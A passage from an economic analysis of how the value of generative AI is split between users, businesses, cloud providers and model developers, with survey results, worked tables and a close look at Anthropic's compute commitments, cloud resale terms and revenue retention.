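Even a much more concentrated market would leave users with about nine-tenths of the value, unless developers could also slow imitation. Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on capital, for all producers together. For AI, that would include the profits of chip makers and cloud providers as well as model developers. OpenAI loses more than it earns, so its share has so far been negative.

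### What chatbot users would want in exchange

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured the gain to American chatbot users by asking what they would accept to go without. In March 2026 they offered each of 1,908 users one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up every AI tool for a month. The share who refused at each price traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average gain per user, $124.50 a month. Economists call this gain, over and above what people pay, consumer surplus. For the whole country it comes to

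$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, against American revenue of about $7 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

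The researchers compare their $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, which would leave American users with at least 92% of the total. The revenue figure is a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and is now out of date. ChatGPT's consumer business alone was bringing in about $20 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Even that worldwide revenue, added to the July estimate for the United States, makes up only about a tenth of the combined total.

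The average depends heavily on a minority. The median user would have given up AI for $11.48 a month, and if everybody valued it that much, the national gain would be only $16 billion a year. About 12% of people refused even $500, and they account for at least $60 of the $124.50 average. The researchers capped every answer at $500, so the true average could be higher. It could also be lower, because people answering a hypothetical question don't have to act on their answers, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Users probably gain more than they pay, but how much more is very uncertain.

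The survey also helps explain why developers can't simply charge more. It asked about all AI tools at once, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them. Someone who would want $200 to give up all chatbots might give up ChatGPT alone for almost nothing if Gemini stayed free. Free rivals therefore hold chatbot prices down, much as open-weight models do for routine work.

### The support agents

In the best-known study of AI inside a company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, and agents who had it resolved about 14% more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). New and less skilled agents gained the most,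 and the most skilled gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software management.

Resolving 14% more issues an hour cuts the labour cost of each issue by about 12%. The employer receives that saving first. The earlier study found almost no average change in customer satisfaction, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba.

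Some of the employer's gain came from its best workers. The evidence suggests the assistant spread their methods to weaker colleagues, so the firm got more use out of knowledge it was already paying for. The top agents gained little themselves, and at Alibaba the AI sometimes disrupted top performers' work.

### What executives report

A 14% gain in one department may not show up in the whole company's results. Two recent surveys asked about whole companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks to survey senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, whose identities they verified. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the yearly survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)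 covers use but not results.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,179 support agents at one firm | Issues resolved per hour | About 14% more |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives' estimate of AI's effect on sales per employee over three years | 89% report no effect; the average is +0.29% |
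| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May to June 2026 | Whether AI has added to the organisation's operating profit | 37% say yes; about 6% report a large effect |
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | Whether the business uses AI | 17–20% |

In the executive survey, 78% of American firms use AI, a much higher rate than the Census Bureau's, but the two measure adoption differently. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one business each. Weighted by employment, its rate rises to 32%, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). The executive survey also included technologies such as robotics and machine learning, and only 41% of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text. Comparisons over time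 also need care, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose between five ranges, from a large fall to a large rise, and assigned each range a value, such as 2.5% for a small gain. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent would probably have answered "no effect", so the average gain of 0.29% may well be too low. The executives also used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, and by about 2.3% in the United States.

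These percentages allow a rough comparison between what companies gain from AI and what they pay for it. American businesses produce somewhat over $23 trillion a year, so a gain of 0.25%, about what the American executives reported, is worth nearly $60 billion. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, so sellers took in more than 60 cents for every dollar that business users gained, before counting the users' own spending on staff and software. Consumers seem to have kept a much larger share of the value.

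The estimate is crude because it compares the effect of all kinds of AI with spending on one kind, and it probably understates the gain for the reason just given. If the American executives are right about the next three years, the extra gain would be worth more than $500 billion a year, at least seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning worldwide from usage-billed models in the third quarter of 2026. Business users would then keep most of the value if their payments to suppliers grew more slowly than their gains.

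### Gains that stop at the worker's desk

Four in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. People tend to overrate their own improvement, but even if the respondents are right, an analyst who finishes a report in two hours instead of four raises the company's profit only if the company gives the analyst more work, hires fewer people or sells more reports. Otherwise the benefit stays with the analyst, who has an easier day.

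Many employees also use tools that their employer doesn't pay for. In a 2025 survey, workers at more than 90% of companies used personal AI accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, almost half of the chatbot users used AI for work, so some of the $172 billion in consumer gains probably comes from making people's jobs easier.

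Among the 6% of McKinsey's respondents who reported that AI had a large effect on profits, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't show that redesign caused the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both.

### The 95% that got nothing

The survey of personal accounts comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report far better known for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Challapally and colleagues worked at Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops ways for AI agents to work together, and recommended such agents as part of the remedy.

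They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. The 95% comes from the bottom row of this table.

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked at a task-specific tool and the 40% that looked but never piloted one. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. If the percentages are of the 52 organisations, two or three succeeded.

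The researchers counted a pilot as a success if users or executives reported a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. They did not check the accounts, and a tool that saved money without anyone mentioning it counted as a failure. In Fortune, Estrada (2025) described the 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, but the researchers had not tested for that.

Their comparison of bought and built tools is weaker still. They write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal builds about 33%. If both rates were right, at least a third of pilots should have succeeded, but the table implies a quarter. They also present nearly the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different measure. They saw far more attempts to build than to buy, but lacked the precise totals needed to calculate success rates. They warn that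 companies that buy may differ in other ways from companies that build.

Most tools that companies build internally use a rented model, so the comparison is of little help in deciding whether to train one. An interview with a corporate lawyer is more relevant. Her firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool, but she still used ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted.

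In the larger surveys too, most companies can't yet point to a financial return. But 37% in the McKinsey survey report some effect on profit, far more than 5%. Neither survey compares the success of bought and built tools. Companies have since become keener to build. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. Those decisions reduce software sellers' revenue and increase the revenue of whoever supplies the agents' tokens.

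### JPMorgan, Walmart and their customers

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is one of the few companies to put a dollar figure on its AI. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about the same amount. The saving is roughly 1% of the bank's revenue. Both numbers include older uses of AI, such as fraud detection. LLM Suite, the assistant the bank built for its staff, runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the spending goes to those developers.

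Walmart has published a more dramatic figure but has not reported any resulting profit. In August 2024 its then chief executive, Doug McMillon, said that the retailer had used language models to create or improve more than 850 million pieces of product information, which would have taken nearly 100 times as many people to do by hand in the same time. Walmart would never have hired those people, so it did not save their wages. The work is worth whatever Walmart earns from better search results and fewer mistaken orders.

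Whether either company keeps its gain depends on what its rivals do. Suppose every retailer sells a basket of goods for $100 that cost it $96, and AI cuts that cost by $1. The table assumes that competition forces prices down only when nearly all retailers make the saving.

| Who uses AI | Price of the basket | Profit of a retailer with AI | Profit of a retailer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | – | $4 |
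| One retailer | $100 | $5 | $4 |
| All but one | $99 | $4 | $3 |
| Everybody | $99 | $4 | – |

Once every retailer has the tool, shoppers receive the whole dollar and retailers earn the same $4 as before. Each retailer still needs the tool, because one without it would earn $3. An executive could therefore truthfully say that AI hadn't raised profits, even though dropping the tool would lower them.

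Price cuts can explain part of the gap between personal productivity and company profit in the McKinsey survey. But they can't explain why 89% of executives in the other survey saw no effect on productivity, because Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales per employee, which price cuts don't reduce. The productivity gains at most firms must therefore still have been small at the start of 2026.

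According to Vivaldi's *The Real Winners of Generative AI Will be Consumers*, three economists associated with the Boston Consulting Group expect that consumers will usually gain and only a few companies will keep the benefit of lower costs, as in the table's last row. Their argument is theoretical, but Nordhaus's half-century of American data suggests the same outcome.

How long a company stays in the table's second row depends, as in Teece's argument, on how easily others can copy it. Any bank can rent the models behind LLM Suite, so JPMorgan's lead must come from its data, its software and its speed in using them. A model trained on private records should be harder to match. Walmart announced one in 2024, Wallaby, trained on decades of its own data. But low prices are Walmart's main appeal to shoppers, so it has a commercial reason to pass savings on even before its rivals catch up. Banks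 may keep savings for longer, because customers switch banks less readily than they switch shops.

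## What do the cloud providers earn?

Most of the computers that run AI are in the data centres of cloud providers, the largest of which in the West are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies can earn money whether a customer rents a general model or runs its own, though not the same amount in each case.

### Four kinds of income

Cloud providers' most obvious income is the rent developers pay for chips to train models and serve customers. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents of every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving its customers) went to Microsoft in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Companies with in-house models also rent chips, but far fewer.

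Cloud providers also take a cut when they resell a developer's model, charge for hosting open-weight and customised models, and own shares in developers.

| Income | Customers use general models | Companies run in-house models |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out computing | large, for training and serving | smaller, for adapting and serving |
| Cut on resale | about 16 cents per dollar of Claude sold | none |
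| Hosting open-weight and customised models | none | the whole price |
| Shares in developers | gains if the developers grow | possible losses |

The company in the earlier example, which processes a trillion tokens a year, pays about $470,000 at average prices for closed models or $50,000 for open-weight ones. If it buys the closed model through a cloud provider that takes a 16% cut, the provider earns $75,000. If the developer also rents that provider's chips to serve the model, at 15% of the price, the provider earns about $70,000 more. The provider then takes in roughly $145,000 from the closed model, compared with $50,000 from the open-weight one.

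A cloud provider has a reason to prefer closed models if the customer buys them through the provider's platform. If the customer was buying directly from a developer that runs on somebody else's chips, the provider was earning nothing, so the $50,000 is a gain. This may be why the big clouds sell both kinds.

### What a sale through the cloud costs Anthropic

A cloud marketplace lets a company buy Claude on its ordinary cloud bill, without a new supplier contract. In 2023 such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue. The share rose to 32% in 2024 and 47% ($2.16 billion) in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a summary of Reuters' reporting. Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google kept $351 million of the 2025 sales, or about 16%. In the first half of 2026 the share of revenue from marketplaces was 48%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*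 (2026).

If the clouds still took 16 cents per dollar, their cut of the $7.8 billion in sales in those six months was about $1.25 billion. That is just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue, in the middle of the 6% to 10% that Axios' source gave. Anthropic's gross margin after the cut would then be about 78%, near the top of the earlier range of 75% to 79%.

| For each $100 a customer pays | Direct sale | Sale through a cloud marketplace |
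|---|---|---|
| Cloud's cut | $0 | $16 |
| Cost of serving the customer | $15 | $15 |
| Left for Anthropic | $85 | $69 |

According to *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026), Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon sells Claude and then gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit. At Anthropic's reported 2025 gross margin of 40%, Amazon's half would be 20 cents of each dollar of sales, close to Reuters' average. At a margin of 85%, it would be more than 42 cents. That share of all marketplace sales in the first half of 2026 would have cost Anthropic $3.3 billion, or a fifth of its revenue, twice the top of the range that Axios reported. The half-share therefore probably covers only some sales, or the two companies have since agreed on terms less generous to Amazon.

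When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI records only about 20 cents of each dollar as revenue, according to Futurum Group. Microsoft keeps the other 80 cents but pays to run the models, whereas Anthropic pays its own serving costs.

That split would also explain the gap between OpenAI's two run rates in September. If partners keep 80 cents of each dollar, a $20 billion gap would require $25 billion of partner sales, well within OpenAI's gross total of $70 billion.

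### Buying from a competitor

Anthropic's largest resellers also make rival models. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and Anthropic names all three big cloud providers as competitors. It warns investors that the providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote Claude. Amazon and Google also collect payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were reportedly collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it.

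張 cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was struggling to buy enough capacity because cloud providers increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic also complained that engineers on Amazon's Bedrock platform were slow to add Claude's new features, while Amazon's engineers disliked how little they could customise Claude.

Anthropic presents selling through the cloud providers as a strength, since no single company could easily match their sales networks. The economist Brad DeLong's blog includes a similar argument, that selling through Amazon gave Anthropic customers and chips without huge fixed contracts. That advantage shrank in April 2026, when Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.

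### When the shares are worth more than the sales

Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026. On September 30 it valued its holding at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The paper gain of about $220 billion is nearly five times the $45.6 billion operating profit that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made in all of 2025.

Most of Amazon's holding in Anthropic is in convertible notes, which Amazon valued at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued at $130.5 billion on the same day. Amazon valued its preferred shares more cautiously, at the price of the last funding round. Valuing both parts at Anthropic's price per share gives about $247 billion, so Amazon's total doesn't look inflated, although it would fall with the share price.

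Amazon also gets its cash back quickly. If Anthropic's commitment is spread evenly, AWS receives $11 billion a year, so within two years it would take in more than Amazon invested. Google ties its investment more closely to results. In April it announced an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once, and it can make the other $30 billion depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

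Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic don't give them control of the company. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, and the class of stock held mainly by "strategic business partners" carries no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Owning part of a developer can also reduce a cloud provider's profit. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft's accounting method required it to report its share of OpenAI's losses, which cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

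### Cloud profits before the largest contracts

The companies' reports for July to September 2025 are a useful baseline because Anthropic signed its current contracts with all three big clouds after that quarter. CoreWeave, the fourth company in the table, specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, mostly for AI. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The backlog is the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered.

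| July–September 2025 | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating profit | Margin | Company's capital spending | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 35% | $34.2 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft (Intelligent Cloud) | $30.9 billion | $13.4 billion | 43% | $34.9 billion | $392 billion |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 24% | $24.0 billion | $155 billion |
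| CoreWeave | $1.4 billion | $0.05 billion | 4% | $1.9 billion | $56 billion |

The comparison is inexact because Microsoft's segment includes older server software, its backlog covers all its business products, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. None of the three giants reported AI revenue separately, and their margins mostly reflect ordinary storage, databases and computing. Of the companies compared here, CoreWeave comes closest to only renting out computing for AI, and its operating profit of about $50 million did not cover the $311 million of interest on its debts.

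On September 30, 2026, the AWS backlog was roughly $578 billion, almost three times its level a year before. Anthropic's $110 billion accounts for 19% of it. But a cloud provider earns no revenue from its backlog until it has built the capacity and handed it over. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the computing it rents from other companies was arriving late.

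### How long does a chip last?

A cloud provider spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so the yearly charge, called depreciation, depends on a guess. In an invented example, a provider rents out computing for $12 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on power, buildings and staff. Its Nvidia chips cost $30 billion, while chips of its own design that do the same work would cost $20 billion.

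| Chips | Expected life | Depreciation a year | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6 years | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 25% |
| Nvidia | 4 years | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 4% |
| Nvidia | 3 years | $10.0 billion | −$2.0 billion | −17% |
| Own design | 6 years | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 39% |
| Own design | 3 years | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion | 11% |

The provider pays the same for its Nvidia chips in the first three rows. If it assumes they will last six years and they earn rent for all six, the 25% margin is right. If customers instead stop renting them after three, the provider has reported $9 billion of profit and must write off the $15 billion of worthless chips still on its books.

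In 2025 most large providers assumed their servers would last about six years, but Amazon cut the assumed life of some of them from six years to five because AI was making equipment obsolete faster. That autumn the investor Michael Burry argued that the true life was two to three years and that the industry was greatly overstating its profits. The usual reply is that an old chip can still serve simple requests after it has become too slow for training. That is plausible when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, when Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity.

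Changing the assumed life of equipment by one year has only a modest effect on a large cloud provider with many other businesses, but CoreWeave doesn't have other businesses to absorb the change. Its depreciation was about $0.6 billion a quarter, assuming its equipment lasts six years. Assuming five years would have added about $0.12 billion a quarter, more than twice its quarterly operating profit.

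### Nvidia's share

In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold $51.2 billion of data-centre products. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Google totalled $93 billion in roughly the same months, though Nvidia also sells to Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and many others. Nvidia's gross margin was about 73%.

In the invented example, depreciation on the Nvidia chips accounts for $5 billion of each $12 billion in rent, or 42 cents of each dollar. If Nvidia made all of that equipment, it would keep about 30 cents of each dollar as gross profit, while the cloud provider would keep 25 cents as operating profit. The provider could therefore earn a healthy margin and still get less of the rent than its supplier.

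Cloud providers can avoid Nvidia's margin on part of their fleet by designing their own chips, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon does with Trainium. They still pay other companies to make the chips, and Google's partner Broadcom also wants a profit.

Anthropic has become a very large customer for these alternatives. It has signed five-year leases worth about $161 billion for TPU systems obtained through Broadcom (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). Its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon bring the total to $392 billion, most of which will probably pay for chips that Google and Amazon designed. A developer that depended on Microsoft or CoreWeave would send much more of its money to Nvidia.

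### From $276 billion to $901 billion

The press has published at least nine totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. They differ mainly because each covers different contracts and because the company kept signing new ones.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $441 billion | Tully | the non-cancellable 70% of seven contracts |
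| $475 billion | Kahn | computing from cloud providers, without chip leases |
| $518 billion | 張 | a leaked draft of the prospectus, with the Broadcom leases |
| $630 billion | Tully | the same seven contracts in full |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | cloud computing plus all chip leases |
| about $800 billion | Parekh, Mowshowitz | commitments to all partners in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | all purchases and leases signed by November 2 |
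| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | the same, in the amendment of November 10 |

Some of the totals are consistent with each other. Kahn's $475 billion plus the $161 billion of Broadcom leases comes to $636 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the October minimum for the three big clouds as $269 billion. A week later the minimum was $276 billion, because Google's part had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

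The $900.9 billion may leave out some spending. Anthropic expects to pay an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google chips between 2028 and 2031, and Sean notes that the company leaves this out of its table of obligations. But some of the money is much less certain than it sounds. SpaceX's prospectus described a deal worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice, so only $3.75 billion of it is certain at any time.

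The $441 billion figure is closest to what Anthropic would have to pay if business went badly, though it predates the November amendments. The $900.9 billion figure better reflects the scale of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's non-cancellable purchases stood at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, so nearly all of these commitments are less than a year old.

The timing of Anthropic's computing commitments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or about $117 billion a year. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year. If computing kept costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year in the late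 2020s, three times its third-quarter pace.

### What if Anthropic cannot pay?

Anthropic had about $228 billion to draw on, counting its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, $14.8 billion of unused credit and the proceeds of its listing. Its costs, excluding computing, stock pay and charitable gifts, were running at about $18 billion a year.

The next table assumes that Anthropic raises no more money, that those other costs stay level, that suppliers deliver on schedule, and that the commitments cover all the computing it needs.

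| Yearly revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall from October 2027 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the current pace) | $55 billion | $101 billion | mid-2029 |
| $68 billion (the current pace) | $21 billion | $67 billion | autumn 2030 |
| $136 billion (double) | none | none | never |

If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could pay for about four years and would run out of money just before its yearly bill falls. This agrees with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025. He described planning around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of the company's forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations. But a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year can easily look safe if we assume no growth. The danger is a fall in revenue, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in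 compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can mostly leave at short notice.

The contracts protect the cloud providers fairly well against a customer that spends less than planned. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. But no clause helps much if a customer runs out of money. The cloud providers would then have to find new customers for the capacity.

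The three big clouds could absorb that. Anthropic's minimum payments to them average about $34 billion a year in total, and what each receives equals 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. If the payments stopped and the clouds rented the same chips to others at half the price, they would lose about $17 billion a year between them. Amazon would lose far more on its Anthropic shares, worth $238.7 billion, because a failure that stopped the payments would also wipe out most of their value.

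Smaller suppliers have much more at stake. Anthropic's yearly commitment to Akamai, a company that speeds up internet traffic, equals 39% of Akamai's revenue. The figure is also 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, while for Nscale, a young data-centre company, the commitment is about 23 times current revenue. Broadcom also lends Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover its chip rent. The loan carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the debt of a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

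OpenAI poses a larger risk to the cloud providers, because it loses far more money and its contracts make up more of their backlogs. Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025. Oracle signed a contract with OpenAI in 2025 reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, compared with revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. Oracle has to borrow heavily to build the data centres before OpenAI pays for them.

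## Which kinds of revenue last?

Oracle is borrowing to build data centres that OpenAI has promised to pay for over several years. But ChatGPT subscribers can cancel at the end of the month, and many companies that buy tokens can stop at any time. Model suppliers' income therefore depends largely on customers choosing to stay.

### Measuring who stays

Retention is the share of customers, or of their spending, that a seller keeps over a given period, usually a year. In an invented example, ten companies each paid a seller $100 last year.

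| What the customers did | Customers | Paid last year | Pay this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | $200 | $0 |
| Halved their use | 1 | $100 | $50 |
| Carried on as before | 5 | $500 | $500 |
| Quadrupled their use | 2 | $200 | $800 |
| Total | 10 | $1,000 | $1,350 |

The seller kept eight of its ten customers, or 80%. Gross revenue retention counts the losses and ignores the increases, which gives 75%. Net revenue retention counts both and gives 135%. A seller that reported only the net figure would look very healthy, although it had lost a quarter of its old income and two customers now supplied 59% of the remaining income.

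Retention depends partly on the switching cost, which is what a customer spends in money, time and risk to change supplier. Moving makes sense when

saving per month × months the saving lasts > switching cost

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on tokens and a rival supplier would do the same work for 20% less. If new instructions, tests and security checks cost $150,000, the company needs seven and a half months to recover the money. If its present supplier matches the rival's price after four months, switching saves only $80,000 on tokens, so the company should stay. If switching cost only $20,000, the company should accept each such offer. Frequent new models therefore cause little switching unless it is cheap.

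Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Rolfes told Lauricella that user retention and contract length would show where the company makes its money. The prospectus provides part of that information for business customers.

### Subscribers who can cancel every month

OpenAI announces how many people pay for ChatGPT but not how many cancel, which is hard to infer from the total. Paying subscribers rose from about 59 million in February 2026 to just over 100 million in December. The table shows how many people OpenAI must have signed up in those nine months at different cancellation rates, assuming an average of 80 million subscribers who each pay $23 a month.

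| Cancel each month | Still paying after a year | Average stay | Paid during that stay | New sign-ups needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 50 months | $1,150 | 55 million |
| 5% | 54% | 20 months | $460 | 77 million |
| 10% | 28% | 10 months | $230 | 113 million |

The same growth could come from a business that keeps most of its customers or one that replaces them all within a year. OpenAI has about 1.1 billion non-paying users who could become paying customers, so even the last row of the table is possible for a while.

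The other evidence is indirect. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that the chatbot's earliest users were sending more messages by mid-2025 than ever before, so many people clearly keep the habit. But the study covered free users as well as subscribers, and loyal free users may never pay. PitchBook describes retention in consumer AI products as behavioural rather than contractual, meaning that people stay because of habit.

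A flat price protects some of the seller's revenue when interest fades, because a subscriber who uses Claude half as much pays the same until they cancel. By Sacra's figures, subscriptions supplied about 22% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when the company's growth slowed, up from 20% in the first half. Lower token prices will have contributed to the increase.

Anthropic also discounts its Team plan for customers who sign up for a year, from $25 to $20 a month for a standard seat.

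### Ten weeks of contracted revenue

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. The company has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. It had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June and, Sacra reports, $13.8 billion at the end of September.

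| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Contracted future revenue at the end of it | $10.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Months of revenue this would cover at that quarter's pace | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Contracted revenue grew by 28% while total revenue grew by 47%, so the contracts covered a smaller share of the business in September than in June. They were worth about a fifth of what Anthropic owed for computing over the next twelve months. American accounting rules allow companies to leave contracts of a year or less out of this total, so the full value of the contracts may be somewhat higher.

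Buyers have reasons to avoid long contracts. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because any competitor's next product could overtake the rest (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)). A long-term discount on tokens is worth little to a buyer who expects another company to release a better model, especially when prices are falling anyway.

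Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, so contracts might seem unnecessary. In June PitchBook had estimated it at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, and on that basis gave Anthropic a very high score for revenue quality. At 140%, revenue would grow 40% a year from existing customers alone.

The 900% figure shows that customers who tried Claude found more work for it. It is much weaker evidence that they will stay, because a large increase can hide large losses. If customers who supplied half of last year's revenue had all left, the rest could have produced the same figure by spending eighteen times as much as before. Losses on that scale seem unlikely, but most of the spending is less than a year old, so few customers have yet had to decide whether to budget for a large AI bill for a second year.

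### Five customers and 40 million

According to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. That was about $0.55 billion each. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, or $8.3 billion.

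Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers was still falling during the year. Sacra estimates that the top five accounted for 21% of revenue in the third quarter alone, which implies about 29% in the first half. They paid an average of about $0.7 billion each in the third quarter, so losing one would have cost Anthropic slightly more than that quarter's price cuts did.

Below them are about 250 customers who spend at least $10 million a year, out of some 1,900 who spend at least $1 million, according to Parekh. The 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. The remaining 40 million or so spent about $230 each. Ordinary losses among the small customers would not show in the accounts, but purchasing decisions at a few hundred large customers could change the company's results within a quarter.

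Anthropic intends to turn away some of this revenue. It estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, Nolan reports. For the first nine months, that comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Earnings from models less than six months old

Models that Anthropic released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Older models therefore earned less than $3.4 billion, down at least 28% from the first quarter, when they earned all of the company's $4.7 billion in revenue. Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled over the same period.

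Most customers who left the older models must have moved to Anthropic's newer ones, or total revenue could not have risen so fast. Moving from one Claude model to the next is usually the easiest switch for a buyer, since the contract, billing and security checks stay the same. Azhar (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that new models set off growth.

If a model earns most of its revenue in about six months, Anthropic also has less time to recover its costs. By the earlier estimate, it needs three to five months of gross profit to pay back a round of research, so a delay of a few weeks in selling the model would use up much of the profit.

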